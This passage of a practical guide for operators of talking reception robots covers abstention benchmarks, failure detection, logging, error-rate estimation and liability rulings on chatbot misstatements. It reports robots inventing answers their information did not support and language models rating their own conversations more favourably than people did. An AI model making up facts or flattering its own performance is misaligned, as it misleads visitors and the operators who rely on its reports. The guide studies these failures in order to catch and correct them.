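GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3 did fairly well on unanswerable questions. All the models did badly when a question was too vague to answer, because they usually guessed what the user meant. For example, "What time does it open?" is too vague if the hospital's sheet covers both a café and a pharmacy. A builder may want to add questions like this to the test set.

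DeclineCraft, published in October 2026, provides the most direct evidence on abstention. Thakur and colleagues asked 27 models 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about Minecraft. The table shows some results when a search supplied five passages per question. "Reasoning" means the model wrote out its thinking before answering.

| Model | Admitted not knowing (unanswerable) | Attempted an answer (answerable) | Accuracy (answerable) |
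|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 87.7% | 78.7% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | 83.3% | 95.7% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3% | 95.1% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.3% | 97.6% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning | 65.0% | 96.4% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, reasoning | 15.6% | 99.9% | 76.3% |

Qwen3.5 has the highest accuracy here but would be the worst choice for a reception desk. Across the benchmark, larger models were more accurate, but neither larger nor newer models were better at admitting that they didn't know. Gemma's good results need some caution because a Gemma 4 model graded the abstentions. The models were free to use built-in knowledge, so a robot with strict instructions should abstain more often than the table shows. The test didn't include any Claude models or the largest models from OpenAI and Google.

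The search settings also affected abstention. Letting a model request another search for more information reduced the average share of gaps that models admitted from 56.4 to 46.4 percent and barely changed accuracy. Adding both re-ranking and a step that rewrites the question reduced that share for all 12 models tested. In MTRAG-UN, however, rewriting follow-up questions that made no sense on their own raised the share of needed passages among the top five results from 39 to 52 percent with the best search method. A builder who improves the search should therefore rerun the unanswerable questions.

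None of the three benchmarks uses speech or a building's fact sheet, so the final choice should rest on the operator's own questions. A buyer can put the same 300 questions to each model on the shortlist, then compare two models at a time on the questions that only one of them failed. If one model failed alone on 12 questions and the other on 4, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven by chance about 8 percent of the time. That is weak evidence for choosing between them, so it would be worth testing more questions.

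## Finding failures while the robot is in service

An operator can't rely on visitors to report a robot's wrong answers, because most of them don't know that an answer was wrong. *NarraGuide* (Hu, Sato and colleagues, 2025) describes a small wheeled robot that guided 20 people round a geology museum over a video call. Two of them asked about a coloured rock and believed that the robot had recognised it, but it had made up the answer. Its language model received exhibit texts chosen by the robot's position on a map, but no camera images, and the developers had told it to use only this context.

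Eleven of the 20 participants said they trusted the robot, some because they knew little about geology. Six noticed that some of its information wasn't quite right but were satisfied with it anyway. One participant liked being able to ask questions without bothering a human guide. Someone who uses a robot for that reason may hesitate to check its answers with staff.

Visitors may even blame themselves for obvious failures. When ARI didn't answer properly in the hospital study by Blavette and colleagues, patients asked whether they were speaking loudly enough or whether their mask was the problem. A researcher was in the room to hear this. When a robot is unattended, its operator can't tell from the number of complaints how many wrong answers it gave.

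### Annotated recordings

In 2023, Blavette and colleagues filmed 28 patients aged 67 to 93 talking to ARI. The first 10 used the older dialogue system and the other 18 used the version with a language model. The researchers divided the recordings into 130 exchanges, each running from a patient's remark to the robot's reply or failure to reply. Two of them then sorted the errors in each exchange into four categories.

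| | Older system (36 exchanges) | Language model (94 exchanges) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to understand | 17 (47.2%) | 16 (17.0%) |
| Unrelated, incoherent or socially inappropriate reply | 13 (36.1%) | 14 (14.9%) |
| Reply cut off before the end | 0 | 14 (14.9%) |
| Technical fault | 4 (11.1%) | 11 (11.7%) |
| **Successful exchange** | 9 (25.0%) | 70 (74.5%) |

None of the categories covers a fluent answer that the robot's information doesn't support. The researchers counted an exchange as successful if the reply was relevant and coherent and dealt with the patient's request. If a patient had asked the way to radiology and ARI had made up the floor it was on, they could have counted the exchange as both successful and free of errors.

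Which failures researchers can count depends on the categories they choose. The older system never produced a cut-off reply, while the new system produced 14. The researchers could count these because they had a category for them, but they had no category for unsupported claims.

The rise in successful exchanges is still good evidence that the conversations went better, but the language model may not explain all of the improvement. The two groups contained different patients, who may have asked different kinds of question, and the developers had improved other parts of the robot too. The 94 exchanges also came from only 18 people, so they are weaker evidence than exchanges with 94 different people would be.

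An operator who annotates recordings should add a category for unsupported claims and give the annotators the fact sheet and live facts as they stood at the time. Unlike written logs, recordings let annotators hear what the visitor really said, so they would notice if someone asked about the cath lab and got an answer about the café. But both researchers had to go through nearly two hours of video for the 130 exchanges, so this method suits a sample better than a month of conversations.

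### Signs in visitors' behaviour

Software that watches visitors could cover many more conversations. Schiffmann and colleagues filmed museum visitors talking to the robot head Mira and gave them a short questionnaire. The researchers then trained programs to identify the 15 least satisfied of 46 visitors from posture, facial expressions and distance from the robot. The best program classified 45 of the 46 correctly, or 97.8 percent. Labelling everyone as satisfied would have been correct for 31, or 67.4 percent.

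The 97.8 percent is probably too high. The software turned each video into 23 series of measurements, such as the angle of the visitor's head over time, and calculated 783 statistics from each series. From these roughly 18,000 statistics, the researchers kept the ten that best separated the two groups. Even if none of the 18,000 was related to satisfaction, about 18 would pass a significance test at the 0.001 level by chance.

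Schiffmann and colleagues trained each program on 45 visitors, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until every visitor had been left out once. The test is fair only if they also chose the ten statistics again each time, without using the visitor they had left out. The paper describes the choice as a step before the test and doesn't mention repeating it. If they chose once, using all 46 visitors, every test visitor had already influenced the program. They acknowledge that the programs may fit these visitors too closely. A trial on visitors from a later month would show how well the method works.

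Even a perfect version of this method would detect dissatisfaction, not false answers. The questionnaire asked whether visitors were satisfied, would talk to the robot again, felt motivated to go on, and could tell when to speak. A visitor could have agreed with every item just after the robot invented a location for the cloakroom. The method is more likely to find misheard questions and false refusals, since visitors notice those.

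People do react to mistakes they can see. For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot in a university corridor for about three weeks. Its 49 users saw 43 errors, such as the robot failing to put a capsule in the machine, and reacted to 42 of them, after 19 seconds on average. A visitor told the wrong floor will probably be out of the robot's sight before reacting.

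The reactions were also hard to interpret. People smiled at 60 percent of the errors, but they also smiled at other moments in 62 percent of the sessions. Some mistook correct actions for errors, such as when the robot used two cups to keep a drink from being too hot to hold.

People's remarks were more informative, at least when they had company. Groups gave details about 96 percent of the errors they saw, while people on their own did so for only 15 percent. Hospital patients often come with someone, so the robot's log may contain remarks like "But the sign says second floor" just after an answer. A program could flag answers followed by disagreement or a repeat of the question. It would find only the errors that someone suspected while still at the robot.

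### Ratings by the robot itself

In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot's language model could fill in the questionnaire in the visitor's place. They gave five models the transcripts of 25 conversations between older adults and a robot head, and told each model to rate every conversation as if it had been the robot. They compared these ratings with the older adults' own, using a correlation that runs from −1 for exactly opposite ratings to 1 for perfect agreement.

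The models were fairly good at judging enjoyment, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.72. But all five tended to give lower strangeness ratings to the conversations that people had found stranger. They also overestimated people's satisfaction and interest. Claude Sonnet gave almost identical ratings each time it repeated the task, so an operator can't assume that consistent ratings are accurate. In a small live test, a Nao robot rated the strangeness of its conversations with four laboratory members at an average of 1.25 out of 5, while the people rated it 3.5.

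None of the questions was about whether the robot's answers were true. A model that sees only the transcript would have trouble judging that anyway, because an invented opening time looks just like a real one. A judge model needs the fact sheet as well as the transcript, and it should be asked only whether the sheet supports each claim.

### Reports from staff and written cases

Help desk staff meet some of the people the robot has sent to the wrong place and can report these mistakes. They can also report when the fact sheet itself is wrong, for example because the café is closing early that day. Comparing the robot's answers with the sheet cannot reveal errors in the sheet.

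A useful report gives the time, the robot's location and what the visitor remembers it saying, so that the operator can find the conversation in the log. The number of reports is a poor measure of how many errors the robot makes, because staff hear only from people who come back.

Some failures deserve a fuller account, and *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (Axelsson, Reimann and colleagues, 2025) recommends writing short narratives called vignettes. The transport robot that invented researchers comes from one of the paper's vignettes. In another, a supermarket robot recommended a wine but couldn't say where it was on the shelves, so the customer chose a different one. A count of completed recommendations would have included this as a success, but the narrative shows that the robot needed to know where the bottle was.

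Axelsson and colleagues advise anyone writing up a failure to begin with more detail than seems necessary, including what they expected and how they felt. The writer should return some hours later to fill gaps and cut what doesn't matter. Axelsson and colleagues also discussed each case in a team whose members had different backgrounds. A written case proves that a failure can happen, but it can't show how often, and it contains only what the writer noticed. An operator should therefore attach the matching part of the log.

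Few such accounts reach other builders. Axelsson and colleagues point out that public demonstrations make it hard to record what happens or to manage people's consent. Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026), in *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public*, blame academic publishing, which gives researchers little reason to submit negative results, so teams repeat each other's mistakes. They have published their own lessons as a free online checklist of 48 topics, which other teams can add to. Companies that sell robots have even less reason to publish their failures, so a buyer should ask a supplier for written accounts of failures as well as success rates.

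### What to log, and with whose consent

*RoboCafé in the Open* (Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) describes a talking coffee robot with a good log. The robot took 148 orders in 12 days in a university building. For every remark by a customer or the robot, the software stored the words, the start and end times and how many people the camera could see. If the robot ignored a remark, the software stored the reason. It also kept the input and output of every call to a language model.

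A reception robot needs a few more items to make unsupported answers traceable.

| What to store | What the operator can find out |
|---|---|
| The recogniser's text and its confidence | Whether the robot may have misheard |
| The model's complete input, including the fact sheet and live facts at that moment | Whether the answer was supported when the robot gave it |
| The model's answer and the support checker's verdict | Whether the checker missed an error or blocked a good answer |
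| What the loudspeaker played, and where the visitor interrupted | What the visitor heard |
| The reason for each fallback reply | Which facts are missing, and which refusals were false |
| The versions of the model, prompt and other software | When a fault began |
| A marker for each new visitor | Whether one person's conversation affected the next |

The loudspeaker needs a separate check. One RoboCafé customer switched the speaker off on two days, and the software still logged replies as spoken. A program could detect this by checking microphone audio for the robot's voice.

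RoboCafé showed a consent form on its touchscreen and took no orders from people who refused to be recorded. Mira waited for visitors to press a button accepting its privacy policy. These rules are reasonable for research in a café or museum, but a hospital shouldn't refuse to give directions to a patient who doesn't want to be recorded. Its robot could answer without storing what was said and count these conversations, so that the hospital knows how many are missing from its checks.

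Text is enough for most checks and reveals less about a person than video does. The hospital can keep audio for a few visitors who agree to it. Even the text will sometimes mention an illness, so the operator should limit who can read it and delete it after a fixed time. If the judge model runs on another company's computers, visitors need to know that their words will be sent there. Blavette and colleagues add that people should be told whether anyone will use the results to train a model.

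### Estimating the true rate

With a log in place, a judge model can check every answer against the information the robot had at the time. The judge will make mistakes even after the operator has compared its verdicts with human labels, so a person should read all the answers it flags and a random sample of the rest.

Suppose the hospital's robot gives 6,000 factual answers in a month. The figures below are invented.

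| Judge's verdict | Answers | Read by a person | Found to be unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 300 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 5,700 | 400, chosen at random | 4 |

The sample suggests that 1 percent of the unflagged answers are unsupported, which would be 57 of the 5,700. Adding the 90 confirmed cases gives 147, or about 2.5 percent of all answers. In general,

estimated rate = (*a* + *U* × *b*/*s*) / *N*

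Here *a* is the number of flagged answers that a person confirmed as unsupported, *U* is the number of unflagged answers, *b* is the number of unsupported answers found in a sample of *s*, and *N* is the total number of answers. Counting every flagged answer as unsupported would have given a rate of 5 percent, and counting only the confirmed ones would have given 1.5 percent. The judge flagged about 61 percent of the unsupported answers (90 of 147).

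Most of the uncertainty comes from the sample. By the Wilson formula, 4 errors in 400 are consistent with a true rate between 0.4 and 2.5 percent among the unflagged answers, so the overall rate could be between 1.9 and 3.9 percent. If the next month's estimate is 3 percent, the robot hasn't necessarily got worse. Reading 1,600 unflagged answers and finding the same share of errors would narrow the overall range to between 2.1 and 3.0 percent.

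The person reading shouldn't know which answers the judge flagged, since knowing could influence their verdict. A program should draw the sample from every hour and language and mix it with the flagged answers. Any answers the operator pulls out because of staff reports or visitors' objections belong with the flagged ones and have to be removed from the pool before sampling. At 15 seconds each, the 700 answers in the example take just under three hours to read. A robot used as little as RoboCafé, which took about 11 orders a day, doesn't need a sample because one person can read everything.

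This estimate leaves out two kinds of failure. Misheard questions usually look fine in the log, so someone has to compare a sample of recordings with their transcripts. False refusals contain no claim to check, so someone should also read the questions that got the fallback reply. Some will have answers on the sheet, and the others will show which facts are worth adding, starting with those visitors ask for most.

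### One failure from report to retest

Suppose a volunteer at the hospital's help desk reports that a man came back annoyed at 10:40 on a Thursday because the robot had sent him to the first floor for radiology, which is on the second. The operator finds the conversation in the log. The transcript reads "How do I get up to radiology?", and the robot answered, "Take the lift on your left to the first floor." The stored fact sheet didn't give radiology's location, so the model invented the floor.

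The operator's first job is to stop the robot from repeating the error. Adding an approved reply that sends everyone who asks about radiology to the help desk takes only a few minutes and is enough until the error is properly corrected.

The next step is to search the log for questions about radiology. Over two weeks there were 31. The robot gave the fallback reply to 24 and invented a floor for the other 7. All seven came after Monday, when a colleague added an instruction to answer whatever part of a question the robot could. The complaint was about only one of the seven, and the version numbers in the log helped identify the new instruction as the likely cause.

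After the facilities manager confirms the facts, the operator deletes the line that marks radiology's location as missing and adds "Radiology is on the second floor. The lift to the left of the entrance goes there." The operator also removes Monday's instruction. If that instruction stayed, the robot would answer correctly about radiology but might still invent a floor for cardiology.

Because the log contains the model's complete input, the operator can replay the seven conversations exactly, first with the old prompt to reproduce the fault and then with the new one. Further tests should use new wordings, spoken questions and departments that are still missing from the sheet. The operator should also rerun the whole set of unanswerable questions, then add the seven questions to the permanent test set.

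The hospital still has to reach the people who were sent to the wrong floor, but the robot has no record of their names. Asking visitors to type them in would help only partly. At RoboCafé, 28 percent of orders came with a nonsense name or just initials. The hospital can ask radiology whether anyone arrived late or missed an appointment at the times in the log, and offer those patients a new appointment. For everyone else, it can post a notice at the entrance and on the robot's screen explaining what went wrong, on which dates, and whom to call.

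If the robot had given wrong advice about fasting or medicine, a notice wouldn't be enough, because the harm might come later, at home. The hospital should then phone every patient who had an appointment during those days.

### Who answers for a wrong statement

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known ruling on this. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on the airline's website told him that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. Another page on the site said that the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets and applied within a week, but the airline refused him the discount.

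To succeed in a claim for negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been negligent in making the statement, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that relying on it had cost Moffatt money. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's statements. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received C$812.02, including interest and fees.

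The case concerned a website, and it doesn't bind courts elsewhere. The same reasoning would probably apply to a robot in an entrance hall, because it is just as plainly part of the organisation that put it there. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but someone who talks to a robot usually leaves with no record of what it said. The operator's log may be the only record, and an operator who doesn't keep one may find it hard to dispute a believable account. Air Canada gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, and the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure.

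*Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) reports a German ruling closer to a hospital's situation. A cosmetic surgery clinic's website chatbot had said that its two managing doctors held specialist titles, which they didn't. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop such statements, although it had already shut the chatbot down. The court treated the chatbot as part of the clinic's own business and held that correct programming was no defence. A clinic could therefore be responsible for a false answer even if it had supplied only accurate facts. The ruling is based on unfair competition law, and the clinic can still appeal.

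Later that month a Munich court held Google liable for AI-written summaries in its search results. *Court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case* (The Star, 2026) reports that the summaries linked the companies that sued to dubious practices, using connections that weren't in the sources Google had attached. Google plans to appeal, according to ORF Middle East. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) points out that the court rejected the argument that users can check the answers for themselves. So a sign warning that the robot can make mistakes may give an operator little protection.

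None of these three cases involved a robot. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act does apply to talking robots. Eckert notes that since 2 August 2026 it has required that people be told when they are communicating with an AI. It doesn't make anyone responsible for the accuracy of an answer. If someone is injured after following a robot's advice, other laws, such as those on product liability, may matter more than any of these rulings.

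Responsibility is harder to divide when a hospital rents a robot from one company and the robot uses another company's language model. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons expect courts, at least at first, to place the risk on the business that uses the technology, especially when a consumer sues. The hospital's contract should therefore state who keeps the logs, how quickly the supplier must correct an error, and who pays if a visitor claims compensation.

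Regular checks may help an operator in only some of these disputes. The Canadian tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care, and a hospital that reads its logs and corrects errors quickly would have evidence of that. Under the Hamm court's approach, the same hospital would still be responsible for the false statement.
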